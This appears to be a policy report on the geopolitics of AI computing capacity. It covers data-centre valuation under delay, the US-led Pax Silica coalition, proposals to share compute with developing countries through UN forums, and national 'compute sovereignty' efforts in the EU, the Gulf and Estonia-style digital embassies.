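The model projects 12 years of income and costs. In it, a company rents out each of Nvidia's GB200 chips for $10 an hour at first, keeps them busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. The model subtracts construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and discounts future money at about 6% a year after inflation. It then adds a value for the business at the end of the period, equal to eight times average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Each result is the average of two cases, one in which the site starts on its own gas generators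 and one in which it waits for the grid. The result for an American site is roughly $10 billion.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million |

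Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that speed matters most. The estimated loss from delay follows almost directly from the discount rate. If a $10 billion project starts a year late, all its income and costs move back a year, and at a 6% discount rate its present value falls to 10 ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion. That loss of about $570 million is close to the model's figure. Delay would have a similar effect on any profitable, long-lived investment.

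A project needs an estimated 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first for the value of a site, which is 3.5% higher than in the United States, and Germany ranks last. One more year of delay would move the United States from second place to fifth. These rankings leave out the 2026 war with Iran, whose forces struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March. In a scenario where a long war delays projects by a year and makes construction and insurance more expensive, the Emirates fall to sixth.

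When one compares countries, the model gives less support to the conclusion that electricity prices are secondary. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the British industrial electricity price at about three times the American one. In their results, the loss rises in proportion to the price, so tripling the price would cost the American site about $880 million. Britain's ten extra months of waiting would cost at most $543 million. A British data centre that paid the industrial price would therefore lose more from expensive electricity than from the delay.

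Revenue matters more than either, since a 5% rise adds about 8.5% to a site's value, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume the same revenue everywhere in their model. When they checked cloud prices, they found that South Korean prices were 23% higher. If that gap lasted, it would more than make up for the country's slow grid, although the check covered only an older generation of chips. They trust the trends more than any single figure, and have moderate to low confidence in their timelines outside the United States.

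The case for a coalition is that the United States is short of power and faces growing local opposition to data centres, while its allies have spare land, capital and manufacturing skill. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, but the United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone. India generates a little over 0.4 times as much as the United States, so without India the group would be roughly level with China.

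Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that AI is safer when democracies control it, because authoritarian officials hide bad news, as Soviet officials did before Chernobyl. They think a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. They say they want to shift the balance of the build-out toward democracies rather than accelerate it overall, but most of their domestic proposals are ways to build faster, and a rival that sees the lead growing may speed up too.

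The Carnegie paper recommends that democracies fix permits and grid queues at home before offering subsidies, and give faster reviews to projects that use clean power or pay for grid upgrades. It also recommends faster screening of investments between allies, joint spending on minerals, shared safety research and common rules for reporting AI incidents. It suggests that Washington negotiate export rules with coalition members and that those rules favour them. The paper calls Pax Silica a good first step but finds few signs of how it will work, and raises concerns about its attention to the Gulf. Pax Silica has admitted the Emirates, Qatar and Kazakhstan for what they can supply, while Carnegie's coalition would be built around democracies.

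### Objections from partners and outsiders

Pax Silica overlaps with earlier American groups. The Atlantic Council traces it to a 2018 digital partnership and the 2022 Minerals Security Partnership, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* describes as still active. Supporters reply that the older groups each handled one part of the supply chain, so a country could be a favoured partner for minerals but a lower-ranked one for chips. A single group can bargain over every part at once. This is a good reason to merge the groups, but Washington has also announced a separate trade bloc for critical minerals.

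Mineral producers have the strongest complaint. The Atlantic Council notes that Australia and India cannot meet the members' needs on their own. The members The National listed in June did not include the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, or Indonesia, which mines more than half of the world's nickel. If members buy raw ore from such countries and refine it elsewhere, they repeat an arrangement that producers have disliked for decades. The Atlantic Council proposes a fund for refineries in the producing countries.

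A new refinery also needs customers who will stay when Chinese producers lower their prices. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* suggests that the US Defense Department could promise to buy a plant's output for 20 years. The State Department's fund for Pax Silica is $250 million, less than half of what a one-year delay costs a single data centre in the Carnegie model. Private investment could be far larger. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* mentions SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the Emirates as possible investors, but found no clear public-private partnerships when it was written. It recommends firm purchase agreements or construction by Pax Silica's first anniversary in December 2026.

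The European Union joined Pax Silica while trying to depend less on foreign technology. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature, which came shortly after a package of laws meant to increase "tech sovereignty", as a contribution to the same aim. Membership is compatible with that aim if it brings investment to European chipmakers. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, warns that Europe bargains from weakness because it has no common semiconductor policy, even though ASML controls the most advanced lithography. Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, gives the supporters' answer in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, arguing that countries achieve technological sovereignty through alliances rather than in isolation.

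The case for relying on trusted partners depends on how reliable those partners are. The American ban in June on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models also covered allies, and neither Pax Silica declaration prevents another such ban. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) asks Washington to assure partners that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted. He expects India to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call such worries understandable but argue that middle powers have no good substitute for American technology and capital.

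Two years before Pax Silica existed, China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. When India joined Pax Silica, Helberg rejected "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Chinese officials could use the same phrase about American chip controls. The Atlantic Council describes Pax Silica more mildly, as an attempt to build an economic order and not just to deny China things, but Helberg's talk of an insurmountable edge makes that harder for Beijing to believe. China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives mineral producers outside Pax Silica another group to join.

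## The case for sharing compute with countries that lack it

Many developing countries have little to trade for a place in Pax Silica. Their governments argue instead that access to compute should be a matter of international cooperation, as access to vaccines already is. They say that a country without compute can neither influence how AI develops nor adapt it to local needs, and that the market will not close the gap in access.

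*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a cycle of dependence. Few universities in poorer countries can afford the chips for serious research, so many of these countries' best engineers leave. Companies abroad build systems on data from richer countries, and poorer countries import them because they have no alternative. The countries that build the systems also lead in writing the rules and technical standards, which tends to preserve their advantage.

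Imported AI systems work badly in many places. Leading speech-recognition systems have error rates below 6% in English but above 60% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of West Africans speak, according to a Gates Foundation report cited in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little digital text.

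### How much compute a country needs

A shortage of chips explains only part of these failures, because adapting a model takes far less compute than training a leading one. Engineers estimate the work at about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. To adapt an open model with 8 billion parameters using a billion tokens of Yoruba:

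6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could train a language model on a billion tokens of Yoruba text in about 33 hours. Training a leading model takes about two million times as much computation. Even if failed runs increased the chip time a hundredfold, the Yoruba model would cost about $10,000 to train at $3 an hour. Collecting that much good Yoruba text would be much harder.

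Running a model for a whole population takes more compute. If 50 million people each asked ten short questions a day, and each question used 0.6 watt-hours, as Ostrovsky estimates, the service would draw 12.5 megawatts on average. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, that is about 5,000 chips. The service would need more chips for busy hours, and many more if people used AI agents. A middle-income country could afford this, but many low-income countries could not.

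The claim about influence is stronger, but acting on it is expensive. A government with 5,000 chips can run a public service, but it has no say in what the leading laboratories build or whom they sell to.

### Four ways to share it

The quickest way to share compute is to subsidise cloud time. A government, donor or company pays part of the bill when a researcher rents chips, and nobody has to build anything. However, the cloud provider or its home government can end the arrangement at any time.

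Several countries can also buy one data centre together and share its computing time. The chips stay busier because one member can use the time that another does not need. The members must first agree on which country will host the data centre and so have physical control of it, and the others need good network links to it. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) records that Canada's development research agency, working with Britain's foreign ministry, had committed $10 million to an "equal compute network". At $3 per chip per hour, that would rent about 380 chips for a year.

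Open-weight models are a third way to share compute, since the publisher has already paid for the training. The United Nations panel notes that users can keep sensitive data locally and that the publisher cannot take the model back. For the same reason, the publisher cannot stop anyone from removing the model's safeguards. Users must also find their own chips to run the model.

A fund could pay for any of these. At the meeting that Digital Watch recorded, Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, proposed a "Gavi for AI", after the alliance that has bought vaccines for poor countries since 2000. One group would raise the money, another would specify what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it out. Steibel said Brazil had only 0.2% of the world's computing power but needed access to computing rather than its own supply.

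Pooled buying would probably help less with chips than with vaccines. Gavi's large, predictable orders give manufacturers a reason to produce more doses, and each extra dose is fairly cheap. Chipmakers already have eager customers. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI told the same meeting that "everyone needs more", so a pool of poor countries would bid against companies like Google.

### India's subsidised chips

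India subsidises cloud time on a large scale. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, a little under half for compute. Cloud companies bid to supply chips at set hourly prices, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the companies were offering about 38,000 chips, and users paid an average of around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

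If users received the full 40% subsidy, suppliers were collecting about 108 rupees, or roughly $1.20. That is well below the usual price of a new high-end chip, so competitive bidding and the inclusion of older chips probably did more than the subsidy to make the scheme cheap.

The Indian government promised one start-up, Sarvam AI of Bengaluru, 4,096 H100 chips for six months to build a model for Indian languages. Running at 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, or a quarter of what it takes to train a leading model. This is enough to train a substantial model from scratch, which few developing countries could otherwise attempt. But India already had cloud companies to submit bids and engineers to use the chips. A country without them could copy the subsidy, but most of the money would go to foreign suppliers.

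### What 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi

India made access a theme of the AI Impact Summit it hosted in February 2026. The final declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists endorsements from 90 countries, the European Union and IFAD, a UN fund for agriculture. The United States and Britain endorsed it after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier, and so did China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Only 12 African countries are on the list, which does not include Nigeria or South Africa.

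| Subject | What the participants say | What they only "take note of" |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Robust digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity are "prerequisites for deploying AI" | None |
| AI resources | They "recognize the importance" of making these cheaper and easier to obtain | The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Research infrastructure | They recognise that making more of it available can promote AI in science | A voluntary network of scientific institutions |
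| Energy | They "underscore the importance" of energy-efficient AI and recognise a set of voluntary principles | The Playbook on Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure |

The declaration does not contain the words "chip", "compute" or "data centre". Its firmest passage, on connectivity, states a fact but sets no target for connecting anyone.

The participants describe the Charter as a voluntary, non-binding framework to promote access to "foundational AI resources", support innovation that suits local conditions, and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems, all "while respecting national laws". "Foundational AI resources" generally means computing, data and models. Taking note of the Charter did not commit any government to supply them. The phrase about national laws leaves room for American export controls, and this probably made the text easier for the US government to accept.

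Negotiators had settled on this weak wording before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated to member states on 10 February, already contains the same passages on connectivity, AI resources and energy, with the same verbs. In the nine days before the final version, the drafters corrected some spelling and grammar and replaced the placeholders A, B and C with the endorsers' names.

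### The first UN Dialogue

In July 2026 the UN held the first annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended over two days, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Compute was formally on the agenda because the General Assembly's mandate, quoted in the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, includes building "capacity in high-performance computing" in developing countries.

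The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most of the others, such as companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. Submissions were voluntary, so this is not a representative survey, but the difference makes sense. Most UN members import AI, and a ministry with no AI to regulate will want to obtain some first. The two priorities also overlap, since a country needs trained staff and some computing power to test whether a foreign model is safe in its own languages.

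An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found little agreement on principles in the participants' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to the analysis, universal access to AI was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments, but it has not yet produced any. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the result as a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

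### The scientific panel on compute

The UN's scientific panel released its preliminary report a week before the Dialogue. The General Assembly had appointed the panel's members in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. According to the report, 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is elsewhere. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* wrongly presented these as shares of all AI computing. Epoch AI's broader estimate leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, probably because smaller countries tend to have smaller clusters. Both the 10% and the 18% include Europe, Japan and the Gulf, so the poorest countries have far less.

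The panel argues that access to AI is not enough. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over its standards and safeguards, and a supplier can coerce it by threatening to withdraw compute. The panel says that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy and national security, and that groups of countries may have to pool money, energy and talent to develop AI. It suggests giving local developers compute credits and cheaper access to commercial models.

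In November the panel published a brief with a different emphasis. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that countries can adapt language models at modest cost using open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. Data received the least investment, although it offered the most opportunity for reuse. The brief alone would give a finance minister little reason to buy chips, but it is compatible with the earlier document if that one is about bargaining power and the brief is about useful services.

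### A fund without money

The idea of a UN fund for AI came from an advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked Guterres for voluntary financing options. He submitted a report on the options, so the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact, lists the first milestone as completed. The report, dated July 2025, aimed to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

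At the New Delhi summit, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing. He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, as quoted in Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as one he had called for. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the next secretary-general will have to find the donors.

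If the fund spent the $3 billion on computing, it would rent only about 34,000 GB200 chips for a year at the Carnegie model's price of $10 an hour per chip, roughly a third of the number at Abilene. The same money could pay for a great deal of language data and training.

The General Assembly's economic committee took up access again in late November, when it approved a Russian draft on supporting the panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European Union objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

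CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) quotes the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov, who said the sponsors of Russia's UN resolution on AI development wanted to widen developing countries' access and prevent a few states and companies from monopolizing AI. The other sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, so some countries may have voted against the resolution as much because of its sponsors as because of its text. The full General Assembly is due to vote in December, but approval would not create a fund or a duty to share technology.

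### What China offers

China has presented itself as the champion of access since 2024, when it sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on AI capacity-building. The infrastructure point, one of 13 in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, computing capacity and data centres worldwide. It also calls for common standards for computing power and support for the global South. The plan does not promise a specific sum of money or number of chips.

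At the conference where China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Members could use it to coordinate training, standards and joint projects. But China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute and cannot freely buy the best American chips, so it has few chips to give away.

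Models are a more practical offer. Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models, which suit the approach in the UN panel's November brief. Chatham House describes many governments as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. China gains influence this way even without exporting chips, because developers who build on a Chinese model will tend to use its successors.

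Chinese companies and institutions are also prominent in writing technical standards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a Chinese state-backed academy leads a new effort to test models through the International Telecommunication Union. The tests could help countries without their own laboratories, but would also let China influence what counts as a good model.

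The United States rejects the approach. CNews reports that in a Security Council debate in September 2026, the American representative opposed global governance of AI, while Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, accused certain major powers of using monopoly to preserve their technological lead. The United States instead offers poorer countries its export programme for complete AI packages.

### Who would pay

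Some campaigners think rich countries owe poorer ones the money. In its UN submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asks governments to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", the climate-treaty principle that rich countries take on heavier duties. It argues that poorer countries have borne most of the long-term burden of extraction in the digital economy. The South Centre (2026), a research body of developing countries, says AI companies take data from poorer countries to train their systems, and wants the scientific panel to work out what that data is worth.

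One weakness of the comparison with climate change is that scientists can measure each country's emissions, but nobody has a comparable account of how much each country's data contributed to an AI company's revenue. Even in climate policy, where the evidence of responsibility is much better, rich countries were two years late in providing the $100 billion a year they had promised. A fund for AI will probably depend on what donors want in return.

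At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments set a target of $60 billion for an Africa AI Fund, to come from public, private and charitable sources. That November, the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting an initiative in five countries and aim to raise at least $1 billion. The private company Cassava Technologies has announced plans for about 12,000 Nvidia chips across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. This would in effect be a shared regional facility, but its customers would have to pay enough to cover the cost.

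In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects that privately financed compute may leave poorer countries more dependent on the large companies the UN panel worries about. This is a real risk if donations come as credits for one company's cloud. A fund could reduce it by giving recipients money they can spend with any supplier.

### Power, skills and rented chips

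Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. The Carnegie model assumes a four-year replacement cycle, so a chip that sits idle for a year for lack of a grid connection or trained staff loses a quarter of its working life. About half the people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide, and that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read a simple text by the age of ten. A ministry with a few million dollars might reasonably spend the money on these problems before compute.

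The benefits of AI also depend on services that shared compute can't provide, such as medical care. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The United Nations panel credits the results partly to an existing care network that followed up on patients who needed treatment.

Countries that lack compute need access to it even before they solve their other problems, because engineers learn by running experiments, and those who cannot get computing time at home have a good reason to emigrate. Renting a modest amount of time for universities would probably keep more engineers in the country than a national data centre that opens in five years.

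Renting is therefore enough to adapt models and train people, and is usually cheaper than building. It is less suitable for a hospital system or tax office that cannot stop working, because access can end quickly, as it did for Anthropic's foreign users in June. A government can reduce this risk by keeping an open model and enough chips in the country to run the services it cannot interrupt, and renting the rest of its computing power.

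## The case for national control of computing capacity

Advocates of compute sovereignty say that when a state relies on foreign computing, someone abroad can cut off its access, read its data or overcharge it. A government that keeps some chips at home to run its hospitals or tax office already accepts part of this argument. Advocates have better evidence for some of these risks than for others.

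### Cut off, watched or overcharged

In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and he lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. According to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), European policymakers cited the episode as proof of how quickly an American company can switch off a service.

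Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* calls it "AI coercion" when a country uses or withholds AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another. It argues that dependence on AI is more dangerous than dependence on oil because an oil importer can turn to many sellers, while a handful of companies control advanced computing and their home governments can pressure them. This is true, but the seller also has something to lose. Washington lost almost nothing by cutting off one prosecutor, but American companies would lose billions in sales if it cut off a large ally. The threat of a cutoff is therefore more credible against individuals, single agencies and small states.

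The risk of being watched has a basis in US law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant, wherever they store it. A University of Cologne legal opinion commissioned by the German interior ministry found that this includes data in European data centres, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. A customer can encrypt stored files and keep the key, but an AI model normally has to work on readable data. Some newer chips decrypt data only inside a sealed area of memory, though the customer then has to trust the chip's maker.

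Advocates of national control have less evidence of overcharging than they have for their other claims. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law, puts the share of the European cloud market held by three non-EU companies at over 70%. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Such concentration makes overcharging possible but does not prove it. In November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations into competition in cloud services.

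### Four things called sovereignty

Politicians use "sovereignty" for at least four kinds of control:

- **Location:** the data centre stands on the country's territory, so its government can inspect it, tax it and, in an emergency, seize it.
- **Ownership:** a domestic company or public body owns and runs the data centre, so no foreign head office can order a shutdown.
- **Jurisdiction:** only the country's own law applies to the data and the operator.
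- **Supply:** the country can get chips, spare parts and software without a foreign government's consent.

Canada shows how a country can have computing facilities on its territory without fully controlling them. Its government has committed 2 billion Canadian dollars to sovereign AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies still operate key facilities, according to Just Security. Canadian officials can enter these facilities, but an American court can order the operator to hand over data, the operator's head office can suspend an account, and the chips come from American designers and Taiwanese factories.

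In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) also distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing, decide what to change and carry out the change. A ministry might own a data centre and still be unable to restart it without a foreign contractor. Cruzes, an engineer at the network equipment company Ciena, offers a conceptual survey rather than measurements. He proposes that operators combine live sensor data, simulations that test each change beforehand, and AI agents that coordinate power, cooling and networks. If the agents ran on a foreign model, the operator would depend on that model too.

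Cruzes also argues that countries need local infrastructure for training because training requires thousands of chips to work in step, which makes it hard to move. This does not follow, because the chips for one training run usually have to be close to each other but can all be abroad.

Few governments could achieve all four kinds of control. The World Economic Forum judges that only China and the United States come close to owning the whole range of AI infrastructure at home. Most other governments mix the options. Singapore, for example, runs more than 70% of its eligible government systems on commercial clouds, but in 2024 it put 270 million Singapore dollars into a national supercomputer for sensitive work.

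### The European package of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, three weeks before it joined Pax Silica, the European Commission proposed a law on chips, a law on cloud and AI, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not risk depending on others for technology that keeps hospitals and power grids running, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the laws. The Commission hopes they will adopt the chips law by mid-2027 and the cloud and AI law by the end of that year.

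The Chips Act 2.0 addresses chip supply. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The law would support chip design, encourage investment in factories and monitor shortages. Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) adds that the law would limit the wait for permits to 12 months. The Commission also wants to create demand for European-made chips. Data centres that use them could get priority grid connections and lower network fees, according to Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations*.

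The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, at a cost of about €200 billion, mostly private money. Member states would designate zones where developers get permits faster. Mondaq puts current capacity at about 10 gigawatts and expected demand in 2030 at 35 gigawatts. Tripling capacity would give about 30 gigawatts between 2031 and 2033, less than the expected demand for 2030. The Commission plans to reach the needed capacity only by 2035.

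The Act deals with jurisdiction through public purchasing, setting four levels of assurance for cloud services. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* summarises the requirements, and Digital Magazin gives the Commission's estimates of how much government data would need the first three.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
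| 1 | The provider stores and processes data in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | The provider is independent of non-EU governments and discloses its software suppliers | 20% |
| 3 | EU owners control the provider, and staff meet citizenship rules | 9% |
| 4 | The provider fully controls its software supply chain, with no foreign interference | About 1% |

Within a year of the law taking effect, each government would have to identify public services that matter for public order, such as defence, policing and parts of health care, and assign them to level 2, 3 or 4. Everything else would need level 1, which the big American companies already meet. Tech Times considers them unable to meet levels 3 and 4 because of the CLOUD Act, although the Commission could recognise providers from chosen countries at level 3. If American companies can qualify for level 2, they could still hold about 90% of government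 data. The law would therefore do more to prevent a sudden cut-off than to keep data away from American courts, except for the most sensitive 10%.

In November 2026 Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the law, presented a draft report. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) quotes van Lanschot's warning that Europe's critical systems run on others' technology and "someone else can switch it off". Solier and van Lanschot want common EU standards to prevent "label shopping", in which providers seek out the country that grants labels most easily, and "sovereignty washing", in which providers present a service as sovereign when it is not. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the two would also extend the assessments to critical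 activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and transport.

The proposal does not limit who may build the new data centres. Digital Magazin reports a warning from the European Pirate Party that easier permits could strengthen the large American companies. Even if Europe tripled its capacity, the main gain could be having more data centres on its territory.

### Europe's public AI computing sites

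The EU also pays for computing directly. Its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies computing time and advice. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven much larger "AI gigafactories". According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU and member states promise to buy computing time as an anchor customer, which should help the companies raise more than €20 billion privately.

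Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the required minimum as 75,000 advanced AI chips at each of four medium sites and 100,000 at each of three large ones. Together, the sites would have at least 600,000 chips, which would need about 1,500 megawatts by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Each large site would match what Abilene was running in December 2025.

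The EU offers up to €500 million for a medium site and €1 billion for a large one, which comes to €5 billion for all seven. Member states would match it, giving the advertised €10 billion of public money. But ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* shows that most of this belongs to a second phase. In the first phase the EU pays €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one:

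4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

This matches Open Future's estimate of what the EU has firmly committed. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and governments have not yet agreed on it.

Bidding has gone slowly. Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, nobody had submitted a bid, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so this alone means little. However, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish approving their own contributions. The deadline for large sites is now 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para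 las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The sites are supposed to start work within 18 months of selection, probably in the second half of 2028.

Quartz (2026) reports that the Commission expects the gigafactories and AI factories together to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. The EU had less than 5% of the world's AI computing in 2025, and its share will still fall if other countries expand faster.

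The gigafactories would be in Europe, under European jurisdiction and majority European ownership, but they would not give Europe its own supply of the chips they need. In December 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU could not yet develop or make such chips and planned to buy them abroad (Orru, *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*). The Commission has since signed letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

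### The Gulf's trade of energy and capital for chips

The Gulf monarchies have a smaller chip industry than Europe, but they have more spare energy, and their state funds can commit billions quickly. They offer American companies energy and money in return for chips and a share of the AI business. Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, argues that cheap oil and gas let them run the energy-intensive cooling their hot climate requires.

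The largest example is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In exchange, the United States agreed to make it easier for the Emirates to buy Nvidia chips, though the chips still need American export licences.

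Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, put the full plan at 2.5 million Nvidia chips, about four times as many as all seven planned European gigafactories would have. The planned power works out at 2,000 watts per chip, a little below Epoch AI's rule of thumb, so the plan's figures for power and chips roughly agree.

The campus is in the Emirates, which own much of it, but American companies run the machines and the US government can stop the flow of chips. The campus does make the two countries depend on each other. Once American companies have valuable equipment in Abu Dhabi and rely on its output, Washington would hurt those companies by cutting the Emirates off. Just Security recommends a similar approach for all countries that can manage it, which is to become indispensable in some part of the supply chain. The Americans will value the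 arrangement less if power shortages ease at home, or if they come to see the Gulf as unsafe after this year's Iranian strikes.

The Emirates are also expanding their computing capacity abroad. G42 plans a supercomputer in India. In February 2025 the Emirates and France agreed on a framework for a one-gigawatt data centre in France, with up to $50 billion of joint investment and "virtual data embassies" in both countries.

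### Digital embassies

A digital embassy reverses Canada's situation because the state keeps its data and systems in another country's data centre but under its own law. Estonia pioneered the arrangement. Large cyberattacks in 2007 had shown how much the country depended on online services, and in 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential government registers in a secure facility there, under Estonian control. Officials could use the copies to restore systems in Estonia if an attack or invasion disabled them. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

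The two countries needed a treaty because ordinary diplomatic law protects embassies and their archives, and a server hall without diplomats is not clearly either. Their agreement makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's police may not enter without Estonia's permission. Bahrain chose a quicker way. It passed a law that lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own rules to designated cloud facilities, subject to approval case by case. A draft Saudi law provides for three kinds of hub:

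- A private hub works exclusively under the guest country's law.
- In an extended hub, an operator or its users may host work under the guest country's law.
- A virtual hub is a shared facility in which foreign work stays under a foreign state's legal authority.

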